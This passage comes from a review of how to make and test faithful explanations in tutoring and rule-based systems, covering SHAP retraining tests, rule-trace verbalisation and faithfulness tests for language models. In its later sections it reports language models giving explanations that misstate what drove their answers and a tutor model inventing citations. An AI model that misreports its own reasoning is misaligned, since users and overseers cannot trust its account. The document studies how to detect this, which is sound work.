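BKT keeps one number per skill, each with a definition. Deep knowledge tracing, introduced in 2015, replaces these with a neural network that uses the whole sequence of answers to predict the next one. It represents the student as a list of numbers, often a hundred or more, which training adjusts to improve predictions and to which nobody assigns a meaning. A log of the network's arithmetic would help a reader no more than the log of Bayesian calculations that Davis considered.

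*Explainable Knowledge Tracing via Probabilistic Embeddings and Pattern-based Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes models with built-in interpretability from methods that interpret a model after training. *RegKT* (2026) takes the built-in approach and ties each state of the network to a single number for the student's proficiency. A teacher can read that number, but it explains a prediction only to the extent that the prediction depends on it.

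The usual way to explain a trained model is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. SHAP, a widely used version, takes the difference between the model's prediction for a student and a reference prediction, and divides it among the inputs. A positive share means the input raised the predicted chance of a right answer, and a negative share means the input lowered it.

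### Padi and colleagues' retraining test

Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, tested whether a SHAP ranking identifies the inputs that matter to a model's predictions. They used two sets of ASSISTments records, one from 2012 with 2.57 million answers from 18,022 students and one from 2009 with 241,212 answers from 2,062 students. From these they calculated 13 inputs with recognisable meanings, such as the problem's difficulty, the student's past accuracy on the skill and the time since they last practised it.

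They explained an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. The model is too large to read, but a version of SHAP can calculate exact shares for it. They measured predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the 2012 data, XGBoost scored 0.777 and deep knowledge tracing, a neural network, scored 0.700. When XGBoost had only the information the neural network received, it scored 0.697, so its advantage came from the extra inputs.

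To test the ranking, they removed the inputs that SHAP ranked highest, trained a new model on the rest and measured its AUC on students it had not seen. They retrained because blanking out an input in the old model would give it data unlike anything in its training. They then did the same with randomly chosen inputs and with two simpler rankings. Split gain measures how much each input improves the trees during training, and permutation importance measures how much predictions suffer when someone shuffles an input's values. A lower AUC means that the ranking found inputs the model needed more:

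| Inputs removed (2012 data) | SHAP | Split gain | Permutation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.688 |

Removing the inputs that SHAP ranked highest lowered performance more than removing random inputs, at every step and on both datasets. The simpler rankings did about as well as SHAP's, and permutation importance did clearly better once seven inputs were removed. The test supports using a sensible ranking but gives little reason to prefer SHAP's. Several inputs overlap, so a retrained model can make up for a missing input by using another. A small drop in performance therefore does not prove that the original model ignored the removed input.

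### How the test exposed a data leak

An early version of the model failed this test, which led Padi and colleagues to a fault in their data. They had measured a skill's difficulty by the share of right answers to it, leaving out the answer the model was supposed to predict. This share reveals the missing answer. Suppose a skill has ten recorded answers, seven of them right. If the answer left out is right, six of the other nine are right, a share of 0.67. If it is wrong, seven of the other nine are right, a share of 0.78, so within that skill the lower share always means that the missing answer is right.

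The trees memorised this code, which was useless for new students, and the AUC on unseen students fell from about 0.77 to 0.63. Skill difficulty accounted for 36 percent of the total SHAP importance. The paper does not explain how the test failed, but removing an input that misleads a model should improve it. The model passed after the researchers calculated difficulty from separate groups of answers.

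They found another leak in the 2009 records, which listed a question once for each skill it involved, with the same result each time. A student's "recent accuracy" could therefore include the answer the model had to predict. On the repeated rows, this input alone predicted the answer with an AUC of 0.965. In one place, the paper attributes the discovery to a check of each input by itself, and in another, to the removal tests. The AUC in those tests had risen from 0.805 to 0.816 as the number of removed inputs went from one to three, which was a warning sign.

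After they deleted the duplicates, recent accuracy fell from first to fifth in the SHAP ranking. They had originally grouped it with the timing of practice and concluded that timing dominated the 2009 data. They withdrew that finding and the advice about spaced review that they had based on it. The original ranking had described the model correctly, since the model did rely on recent accuracy. But the model was faulty, so as with the rule about asthma and pneumonia, a faithful explanation would have misled anyone who took it as a fact about students.

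### What a ranking for the whole model can tell one student

Problem difficulty came first in the final ranking on both datasets, so it moved the predictions most when averaged over thousands of answers. Another input may have mattered more for a particular student. Because the ranking ignores plus and minus signs, it also does not show whether an input raised or lowered a prediction.

Padi and colleagues' examples show why a factor's overall importance doesn't explain the prediction for an individual student. One student had answered none of 21 questions correctly, and the model gave a 10.8 percent chance of a right answer. Recent accuracy and past accuracy on the skill had the two largest shares, and together they divided the odds of a right answer by about twelve. For a student with a perfect record, the largest share came from an easy problem, which raised the prediction. For a third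 student, a hard problem lowered it. Telling all three that "difficulty is the most important factor" would describe the model accurately but wouldn't help any of them much.

A faithful message to the first student would be, "The model predicts that you will find this question hard, mainly because of your recent answers." It should not also recommend a remedy, because the shares describe which inputs influenced the model's prediction, and changing one of those inputs might not help the student learn. The researchers tested only the overall ranking. They did not check whether one student's shares would survive retraining or a removal test, and they call this the most important unfinished work.

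One of the 13 inputs is how long the student spends on the current question. The tutor cannot know this in advance, so a message that cites it can explain a prediction only in hindsight.

### Different methods, different reasons

Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, applied five explanation methods to neural networks that predicted whether students would pass an online course. Each method explained the same predictions, for 100 students from each of five courses at a Swiss university. The importance scores clustered by method rather than by course, so the explanations depended more on the method than on the course.

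In a course on digital signal processing, a method called LIME assigned all the importance to the second half of the course, mostly to how students watched videos. Another method, CEM, also picked out first-week behaviour and quiz activity. Depending on which report a teacher received, they might look at a student's recent video watching or at how the student began the course. Swamy and colleagues checked three of the methods against the instructor's map of which weeks built on which, and all three only partly recovered the links.

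Some of this disagreement is less worrying because the methods calculate different things. LIME makes small changes to one student's data and fits a simple model to the results. CEM, as used here, looks for what must stay absent for the prediction to stay the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement reveals a fault only when the methods calculate the same quantity from the same starting point. Even SHAP's rankings can depend on how missing inputs are handled. On Padi and colleagues' 2009 data, one way of handling them ranks past accuracy on the skill above response time, and another reverses the order.

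That defence helps a researcher more than a student, who sees one reason and cannot know that another method would have given a different one. A tutor can reduce the problem by wording the message to match what the method calculates. For example, "Compared with a typical student, your quiz activity lowered the prediction" fits SHAP. "If you had done more quizzes, the model would have predicted a pass" needs a method that searches for the smallest change that reverses the prediction.

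The reason can also depend on which model the developers chose. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same prediction about the same case, using 20 general datasets rather than educational ones. In 76.8 percent of the comparisons, the models differed in at least one of their three most important inputs, and in 8 percent they had none in common. Each explanation could still be faithful to its own model. If the same is true of student data, a tutor that switched models could give a student the same prediction for a different reason, even though the student had done no new work.

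## Using a language model to word explanations without inventing reasons

A rule trace, a matched buggy rule and a SHAP share all have to become sentences before a user can read them. The older systems mostly used templates for this. A language model can write more natural sentences and adapt them to the reader, but it can also supply a reason that the program never used. Whether anyone can catch it doing so depends mainly on who decides the answer:

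| Who decides the answer | What the model writes | What the explanation can be faithful to |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The answer and the reasons for it | The model's own computation, which nobody can read directly |
| A rule engine, test or proof checker | A wording of the recorded steps | The trace, which anyone can compare with the text |
| A person who supplies a reference answer | Reasons why that answer is right | The reference solution if it shows its working, otherwise only the answer |

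### When the model solves the problem itself

*The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints* (2025) tested four language models on 358 problems in propositional logic. The best of them then wrote hints for 1,050 situations that students had reached in a logic tutor. About 75 percent of the hints were accurate. Human experts rated a fifth of them and found them clear and consistent, but weaker at explaining why the tutor was giving them. The model had no reasoning trace to draw on, so it had to compose that explanation itself, and its account of its own reasoning may not match what it computed.

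A checker can make such answers more reliable. In *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026), models derive conclusions from ontologies, which are formal definitions of a subject's concepts, and a reasoning program called ELK verifies each step. A proof that passes is valid, so a student can learn from it, but it isn't a record of how the model reached the conclusion.

### When the model receives the answer

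*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) includes a prompt containing a question, a predicted answer and an instruction to explain "why this predicted answer is correct". If the question were 52 − 27 and the predicted answer 35, a model that followed the instruction would have to argue for 35. Rex, the reconstructive explainer, could instead fail to find an argument. Another prompt in the study asks why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong, which gives the reader possible grounds for rejecting it.

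A lecturer's solution is a safer starting point because it is usually correct. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, evaluated feedback that GPT-4 wrote for a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich. The exam ran on StudyLabs, a commercial platform that sends the model the task, the lecturer's solution, the scoring guidelines and the student's answer. The platform's standing instructions tell the model to keep to this material, use "positive, motivating language" and add examples or analogies. They do not tell it to mark which sentences come from the lecturer and which it added, so students cannot tell them apart.

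Seventy students worked through up to 38 tasks and received 2,389 pieces of feedback. One researcher read them all, and another checked those flagged as faulty. They found errors in 167, or 7 percent. Errors were more common in feedback on wrong answers, where students most needed an explanation, at about 11 percent, compared with under 3 percent for right answers.

In 14 cases GPT-4 displayed the lecturer's short formula for chi-squared, a measure of association between two variables, but explained a longer method that starts by calculating expected values. Both methods are valid, so the explanation was statistically correct, but it was unfaithful to the formula above it. In another 10 cases GPT-4 rejected students' correct answer of 0.3021 euros because the reference solution gave 30 cents.

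Two tasks produced 64 of the 167 faulty pieces. In one, GPT-4 kept using an old data table after the exam had introduced a new one. In the other, it treated a variable for whether a household had children as the number of children. A lecturer who tried a few sample answers on each task would probably have noticed both errors. The study used an early version of GPT-4, so it is a better guide to the kinds of error than to how often current models would make them. If the model added a true reason that was not in the lecturer's solution, the explanation would be unfaithful, but the 7 percent would not include it.

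### Giving the model only the trace

When a rule engine decides the answer, the builder can limit the model to wording and check the result. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Get the right trace.** Fast engines often rewrite their rules before running them. *Recovering Explanations from Transformed Rule-Based Ontologies* (2026) points out that this preserves the conclusions but can change the derivations. An optimiser could merge the three car rules into one that goes straight from the spluttering and the gauge to the filter, and the log would no longer mention fuel supply. The builder then has to map the log back to the original rules.
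2. **Pass only the conclusion and the numbered steps.** The model should not see facts that no rule used, such as the fuel-pressure reading. If a step is too trivial to show, the program should remove it here, by a fixed rule. *RECON* (2026) divides the work in a similar way to generate test cases for AI agents: ordinary code fixes the facts and their order, and models only put them into words.
3. **Require a step number for every sentence.** The instructions should also forbid new causes and changed figures. *Behavioral Intelligence Platforms* (2026) gives a model such instructions for reports on user behaviour, including a preference for "associated with" over "causes". But it also requires a recommendation at the end, which invites the model to go beyond its facts.
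4. **Parse the text back into steps.** A separate program, which cannot see the trace, turns each sentence into the form the rule engine uses.
5. **Compare the two.** Every step must appear in the text, and every claim in the text must match a step. Words that the parser cannot interpret count as a mismatch, since an invented reason may use concepts the rule base lacks.
6. **Print a template if they differ.** It can be very plain. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, produces lines such as "Evidence: has signed contract (input 0) = False" and refers to earlier steps by number.

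A model can also draft the rules that the engine runs. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system in which a model turns legal text into eligibility rules and cites a clause for each criterion. The system checks that the cited clause exists, but this doesn't confirm that the clause supports the rule. If the citation is missing or invalid, the system looks for a clause with similar wording. That clause may have had nothing to do with the rule, so the system should label it as a match found later.

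### A true reason that the rule does not contain

MYCIN's steroids rule makes a good test because the missing reason is well known. Suppose all the rule's conditions are certain, and the program passes these steps to the model:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is receiving corticosteroids.
5. From steps 1 to 4, Rule 543 gives evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

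The model writes: "The patient has bacterial meningitis, with only circumstantial evidence about the cause (1, 2, 3). The patient is also taking corticosteroids (4). Because steroids weaken immunity, there is evidence for *E. coli* at 0.4, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* at 0.2 and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* at 0.1 (5)."

| Claim recovered from the text | Step cited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial meningitis, circumstantial evidence only | 1, 2, 3 | Match |
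| Patient receiving corticosteroids | 4 | Match |
| Evidence for three bacteria, with their certainty factors | 5 | Match |
| Steroids weaken immunity | 5 | Not in the trace |

Every figure is right and every sentence has a valid step number, so a program that checked only these details would accept the text. The comparison rejects it, so the user gets the template instead: "Rule 543 applied because the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids," followed by the three bacteria and their factors.

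The sentence should be rejected even though it is medically correct, because a physician who read it would think the program had assessed the patient's immunity. The physician might then wrongly expect Rule 543 to cover a patient whose immunity is low for some other reason, or to make an exception for a very small dose of steroids.

The program can still give the medical reason under a separate heading, such as "Medical background, not used to reach this conclusion". It should use stored text that a specialist has reviewed. In a system like XPLAIN, the reason could have its own numbered entry, labelled as a justification. The model's sentence would then pass if it cited that entry and presented it as the reason for the rule.

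### Dropped steps and guessed goals

Baldazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Enterprise Knowledge Graphs with LLMs and Ontological Reasoning*, use a language model to reword the rule engine Vadalog's explanations of who controls which company. Templates first turn Vadalog's reasoning trace into a chain of "since... then" sentences: company A owns 0.56 of B, 0.56 is higher than 0.5, so A controls B, and so on to company C. The researchers then ask the model for "a more readable version", which begins, "A's direct ownership of 0.56 of B translates to its control over B." This is easier to read, but it omits the comparison with 0.5, so readers can no longer tell that a stake of 0.49 would not have been enough.

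Colombo and Ceri (2025), in *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs*, warn that explanations written by a language model may have critical omissions of this kind. Their method, developed for rules at the Central Bank of Italy, doesn't use a language model. It analyses the rules in advance to find a limited number of reasoning patterns, then uses those patterns to generate fluent explanations that are guaranteed to be correct and complete.

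Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, measured how much a language model's explanations improve when it is given the steps of a decision. They trained a decision tree to imitate each of several simulated rescue workers, then had GPT-4 explain the worker's behaviour from the path through the tree that led to a particular action. For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote explanations from examples of situations and actions. A human expert judged 20 explanations of each type. In ambiguous situations where the worker was exploring, GPT-4 identified the strategy correctly in 90 percent of cases with the path and in none with the examples.

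The model identified the worker's specific goal in only 35 percent of the same cases, even with the path. The path contains the conditions that the tree checked, so a reader can only infer the goal from it. A builder who wants explanations to include goals should record them in the trace, as NEOMYCIN did with its tasks, instead of having the model infer them. Zhang and colleagues also observed that lay readers struggle to spot invented facts, so relying on users to catch a wrong goal would be unwise. Since the tree only imitates the worker, even a perfect wording of its path might misreport how the worker decided.

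### Reading the text back

The round-trip check is only as reliable as its parser. *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) measured a harder version of the parser's task, translating a student's proof from English into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. If Lean rejects a step, the tutor searches for a next step that leads to a complete proof, and a language model turns Lean's error message and this step into feedback. The translator was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers wrote the proofs themselves and made the incorrect ones by deleting a step.

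| What the model had to translate | Correct without a reference proof | Correct with one |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps of correct proofs (900) | 32.9% | 56.8% |
| Whole correct proofs (150) | 6.7% | 18.0% |
| Incorrect proofs, up to the error (146) | 14.4% | 30.1% |

The reference proof helped, but in 51 percent of the model's wrong translations, it had copied a step from that proof in place of the student's. In a round-trip check, a parser that could see the trace might likewise copy from it instead of parsing a faulty explanation, and then report a match. The parser should therefore work without the trace, even if it makes more mistakes.

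Most of those mistakes then make the explanation less fluent rather than less faithful. If a parser reads each sentence correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a faithful explanation of five sentences passes 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵), and the user sees a template otherwise. At 99 percent accuracy per sentence, it passes 95 percent of the time. Sentences written from a known list of steps should be much easier to parse than student proofs, but a builder would have to measure this for each rule base.

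Patel and colleagues had two graduate students rate the feedback on 21 incorrect proofs on a five-point scale. The tutor's hints scored 3.7 for accuracy, compared with 3.1 for hints from a model working without Lean. Both systems scored 3.4 for identifying the error. The tutor had translated all 21 proofs correctly, so the ratings exclude cases where a mistranslation could lead it to mark a good step as wrong.

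A second language model could do the comparing, but it also knows that steroids weaken immunity and may accept the claim for that reason. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to detect this. A verifier estimates the probability that a claim is supported, once with the cited text visible (p₁) and once with it blacked out (p₀). The difference shows how much the cited text contributed. The test measures it in bits and compares it with what the writer's stated confidence (c) would require:

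- Observed = p₁ log₂(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) log₂((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))
- Required = the same formula with c in place of p₁

With invented probabilities, the claims about steroids might come out like this:

| Claim | p₀ | p₁ | c | Observed | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steroids weaken immunity | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.103 |
| This patient is receiving corticosteroids | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 3.12 | 2.88 |

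The claim about immunity fails because the verifier would have accepted it without the trace, while the claim about the patient passes because only the trace could have supported it.

*TRUE* (2026) uses a different check, in which a verifier has to recover the correct answer from the explanation alone. This can expose a missing step, but it would not catch the added reason about immunity, because the verifier could still identify the three bacteria from the rest of the text. A round-trip check therefore has to compare the steps as well as the answer.

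### A tutor that narrates test results

Pisan's programming tutor can compile a student's code and run it against tests, and the language model may only describe the results. Another program removes solution code from the model's replies. On risky turns, a second model judges the draft without seeing the student's message. If the draft breaks the rules, the tutor's model rewrites it once. If the new version still contains forbidden code, the student sees a template instead.

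During testing, Pisan found that a rule meant to prevent unsupported claims was causing them. The model had to base every claim about the course on retrieved material, and when the search returned nothing relevant, it made up a plausible citation. The judge was sending back 43 percent of replies to honest requests for help, and about two-thirds of the failures Pisan examined were invented citations. He changed the rule so that the model cited only sources in the current search results and otherwise used plain words. This change and another to how much help the tutor could give with code reduced the rate to zero. Requiring a step number for every sentence could also lead to false citations, which is another reason to check what each sentence claims.

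The checkers also made mistakes. Half of the apparent violations in the first run were genuine citations that an auditing model marked as unsupported because it had not received the retrieved sources. Later, the judge flagged an ordinary fact about the programming language because no course document contained it.

Each run had only about two dozen scripted turns and no real students, and language models judged the results. Pisan's four criteria concern withholding solutions, helping honest students and protecting exams. They do not directly test whether the narration adds a cause that the test result does not establish. Running the code might show that a program fails on an empty list, but "because your loop starts at 1" would be the model's own diagnosis. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) recommends that feedback not sound authoritative when the system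 has no reason to be sure. The tutor could say that the program fails this test and that the start of the loop is one possible cause.

### Describing how people think

A tutor has no log of a student's thinking for the model to reword. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) compares GPT-4.1's remarks with 630 made by 10 students as they thought aloud while solving chemistry problems. The model was given what a student had just said and had to produce the next remark as a novice would. Its remarks were longer and more orderly than the students'. After a student said only "Two atoms", it set out a solution to the whole problem.

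The model also overestimated the students. They got about 36 percent of steps right, but its average prediction was 69 percent, and 83 percent when it had more information about the problem. The sample was small and the prompts were deliberately simple, although a second model showed the same tendencies. If a tutor lets such a model describe how a child arrived at 35, the model is likely to produce a tidy line of reasoning that the child never followed. It is safer to give the model only the tutor's diagnosis, including any doubt about it.

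Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to recover the reasoning of expert teachers. GPT-4o read 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's and an expert's reply to a student's mistake, and listed the steps experts follow. One group of novice tutors received this list, and another received guidance that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four experts. The study included 456 novices across five conditions, and GPT-4o scored their replies to students from 0 to 10.

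Novices with the model's list came 0.52 points closer to the experts' scores than those with the interview-based guidance. The advantage was in how caring the replies were (0.82 points), while the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant (p = 0.646). The model's list had separate steps for acknowledging effort and giving encouragement, which the interview-based guidance offered only as options.

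The title claims more than the study shows. GPT-4o received finished replies and wrote reasons that fit them, as a model does when it justifies a supplied answer. The list was good advice, but the study has no record of the experts' thoughts to compare it with. The interviews may not have captured those thoughts either, as Clancey's experience with physicians suggests.

### Is freer wording worth the risk?

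Templates can be stiff. For turning logical formulas into English, *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) notes that templates take manual work, while a language model is more flexible but adds another possible source of error. There is also evidence that model-written explanations can teach. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026), a review, reports a study in ASSISTments in which explanations from GPT-3, which is much older than current models, did better than no help and as well as teachers' explanations.

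In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested whether a language model can improve on a prepared explanation by tailoring it to the student's error. They taught 400 adults to write equations for problems about fences. After each attempt, participants got the correct answer alone, the answer with a prepared explanation, the same explanation plus a few sentences from a language model about their own error, or a dialogue of guiding questions from a model.

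The researchers found no evidence that the personalised sentences improved learning. They acknowledge that the sentences were added to the prepared explanation and may have been redundant. The dialogue did improve scores on questions like those participants had practised. Participants who had the dialogue scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on these questions than the two groups given explanations (p = 0.048), but they did no better on other questions and spent nearly twice as long on the session.

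Colombo and Ceri also report that their template-based explanations were comparable in quality to those of language models. This suggests that a tutor loses little quality by keeping its statements about why it marked a step wrong close to the trace. It can give the model more freedom in the questions it asks next, because a question such as "How much fencing would you need if there were no gate?" doesn't describe how the tutor reached its judgment.

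## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A hospital or school approving a finished system cannot tell whether the system's explanations are faithful just by reading them. Someone has to change the program or the case, run the program again, and compare the result with what the explanation would lead a reader to expect. With a rule-based system, the evaluator can also check the explanation against the steps the program took.

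### Tests for a program with readable rules

To replay an explanation, the evaluator gives the interpreter only the facts and rules that the explanation cites, and checks whether it reaches the same conclusion. In the car program, the spluttering, the gauge reading and Rules 2, 3 and 1 are enough to conclude that the filter is clogged. If the explanation omits the gauge reading, nothing satisfies the second condition of Rule 1 and the replay stops there. A successful replay shows that the cited steps are sufficient. But a knowledge base may contain two routes to the same conclusion, so the evaluator also has to check the log to see which one the program took. Decisions made outside the rules, such as those made by the LISP code that chose many of MYCIN's drugs, need separate tests.

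Deleting a cited rule and rerunning the case tests whether the conclusion depended on that rule. Without Rule 3, the car program cannot establish that there is petrol in the tank, so it no longer concludes that the filter is at fault. If the conclusion stays the same, another rule may have replaced the deleted one. For instance, deleting one of MYCIN's ordinary rules about an organism's response to oxygen may cause the program to use the fallback Rule 086, which it did not use in the original run. Comparing the logs of the two runs, as well as their answers, can show whether this happened.

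An evaluator can test whether a program used a cited fact by changing that fact. If the evaluator sets the gauge to zero, the faulty car program still diagnoses a filter problem, which shows that its explanation about the tank is false.

Changing a fact that an explanation doesn't cite can reveal an omission, such as the age limit that Clancey's infection script left out when it explained the alcoholism rule. The conditions in the rule base are a ready list of facts to try.

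One case is seldom enough for this test. The Mission Planning Assistant's explanation left out its daylight requirement, but changing the published case from day to night would not reveal the omission, because the missiles alone ruled out the A-10.

Editing a rule tests whether the explanation changes with the program. If an evaluator changes a rule's threshold, the new value should appear in the explanation, but it won't if the text is canned. The evaluator could test the interpreter the same way, by changing the order in which MYCIN tries its rules, using the HOW command to ask which rules come next, and comparing the answer with what MYCIN then does.

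### When deleting a rule misleads

Suppose two rules support the same fact, one with a certainty factor of 0.8 and the other with 0.5. MYCIN's formula combines them to 0.9. Many later rules need only a certainty above 0.2 to treat the fact as established. The last column below shows what one such rule, with a factor of 0.7 and no weaker condition, would then contribute to its own conclusion:

| Supporting rules present | Certainty of the fact | Do later rules apply? | Contribution of a later rule |
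|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | Yes | 0.63 |
| Only the 0.8 rule | 0.8 | Yes | 0.56 |
| Only the 0.5 rule | 0.5 | Yes | 0.35 |
| Neither | 0 | No | None |

When either of two rules is enough to keep the later rules running, deleting only one leaves the conclusion unchanged. An evaluator who deletes them one at a time and checks only whether the conclusion survives will decide that neither rule mattered, and will fault a faithful explanation for citing both. But deleting both would stop the reasoning. The same problem arises whenever a conclusion has two causes that are each sufficient.

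A better test is to remove all the rules that support the fact, restore them in every combination, and record the fact's certainty each time. A rule can contribute if adding it to at least one combination raises the certainty or makes a later rule apply. The tester then checks the log to see whether the rule succeeded in the original run, which excludes stand-ins such as Rule 086.

Shortcuts can fail. Deleting one rule at a time and comparing certainties works in this example, since the fact's certainty drops from 0.9 to 0.8 or 0.5. But if one rule had a factor of 1.0, the certainty would be 1.0 with or without the other rule. Restoring rules one at a time would reveal the second rule in that case, but it fails for two rules with factors of 0.15, because neither reaches 0.2 alone, while together they reach about 0.28.

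Testing every combination of two supporting rules takes four runs, five rules take 32 and ten take 1,024, so the evaluator will have to sample combinations for large groups. The evaluator can use the same runs to divide the credit between the rules. The 0.8 rule adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, an average of 0.6. The 0.5 rule adds 0.5 or 0.1, an average of 0.3. The shares sum to 0.9. SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs by the same kind of averaging.

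### When nobody can read the steps

When a language model explains its own answer, there is no log to check the explanation against. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that researchers have no gold standard for faithfulness because they don't know the model's underlying reasoning, so every existing measure is a proxy. It also argues that people probably can't judge faithfulness by reading the explanation.

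Checking whether an explanation agrees with human reasons is a poor substitute for testing whether it is faithful. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers with objectives that pushed their explanations towards the objects people would point to. Agreement with the human choice rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but the explanations did not reliably become more faithful. Accuracy on images where misleading cues no longer matched the right answer rose by at most 1.6 points.

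Before choosing a test, the evaluator has to decide which kind of faithfulness to measure. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, where the text accurately describes how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on reasoning that the model wrote beforehand. An explanation written after the answer can be faithful only in the explanatory sense, which is usually the sense that matters to a physician or student who asks "why?"

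### Does the explanation help someone predict the model?

Someone who reads a faithful explanation should be better at predicting how the system will answer similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this kind of expectation into a test for language models:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it predicts from a short description whether a patient has heart disease.
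2. The researchers choose a similar question from the same dataset, such as a patient who differs in one or two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question, the first model's answer and the new question. It predicts the first model's new answer, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new question, and the researchers check both predictions.

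The score, called normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent. A score of 100 percent means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions less accurate.

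Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, with five predictors. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave scores of 11 to 37 percent. The scores fell short of 100 percent partly because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. A predictor that knew each model's most likely answers would have scored 78 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91 percent for Gemma-3-27B, but the real scores were about 35 percent for both.

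A plausible explanation from any source might help a predictor, so the researchers also swapped in explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. The table covers the top three models in each family:

| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
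| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues conclude from the difference that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The difference is consistent, but the outsiders' explanations still earned 88 to 95 percent of the score. The outside models had no access to how the first model decided, so their explanations were reconstructions, like those from Rex. A score of 35 percent therefore doesn't measure how much of an explanation comes from the model's own reasoning, and the test should include a comparison with an outside model.

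Averages also hide bad individual explanations. Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers put the women in the car's path and the men to the side, it swerved into the men.

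Scores ranged from 6 percent for moral dilemmas to 43 percent for diabetes, so a hospital or school should run the test on its own kind of cases. The new cases need to be realistic and close to the original. If they are too different, the predictor has to guess what information the model has about the new subject, and the explanation can't help with that.

### Does the explanation mention what changed the answer?

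Another test inserts a detail into a question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that detail. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model might first answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful, but answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit after the tester inserts "secretly" before "stayed late". A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy. An explanation that talks about generosity instead leaves out the detail that changed the answer.

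Siegel and colleagues found a clear failure of this kind. They gave Qwen2.5-72B a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and asked whether it followed that the man was outdoors. The model assigned a 99.8 percent probability to the answer that the text left this open. When they changed "building" to "greyish building", it assigned a 93.8 percent probability to the answer that the man was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the colour.

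An early version of the test counted only how often explanations mentioned the details that changed an answer. A model could get full marks by repeating the entire question every time. The newer test therefore also includes insertions that made no difference, which a good explanation should leave out. Suppose a tester makes 100 insertions:

| | Explanation mentions the detail | Explanation does not mention it | Total |
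|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Answer did not change | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The score is the correlation between influence and mention. For a table like this one, the formula multiplies the two cells where influence and mention agree, subtracts the product of the other two, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

(15 × 60 − 5 × 20) / √(20 × 80 × 35 × 65) = 800 / 1,908 ≈ 0.42

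A perfect score is 1, and a score of 0 means mentions carry no information about influence. This model would have scored 15 out of 20, or 75 percent, on the old test, which didn't count the 20 unnecessary mentions.

The correlation depends on how often insertions change the answer. Suppose the model still mentions three-quarters of the influential insertions and a quarter of the others, but only 20 in 1,000 are influential. The score falls from 0.42 to 0.16, although the model's explanations are no different. In practice, inserting random words rarely changes an answer. On one of Siegel and colleagues' datasets, only 1.4 percent of insertions changed the answer of one large model. When influential insertions are that rare, the correlation tends to be higher for brief explanations, because they mention fewer harmless insertions. An evaluator should therefore report the two mention rates as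 well as the correlation, or use equal numbers of influential and harmless insertions.

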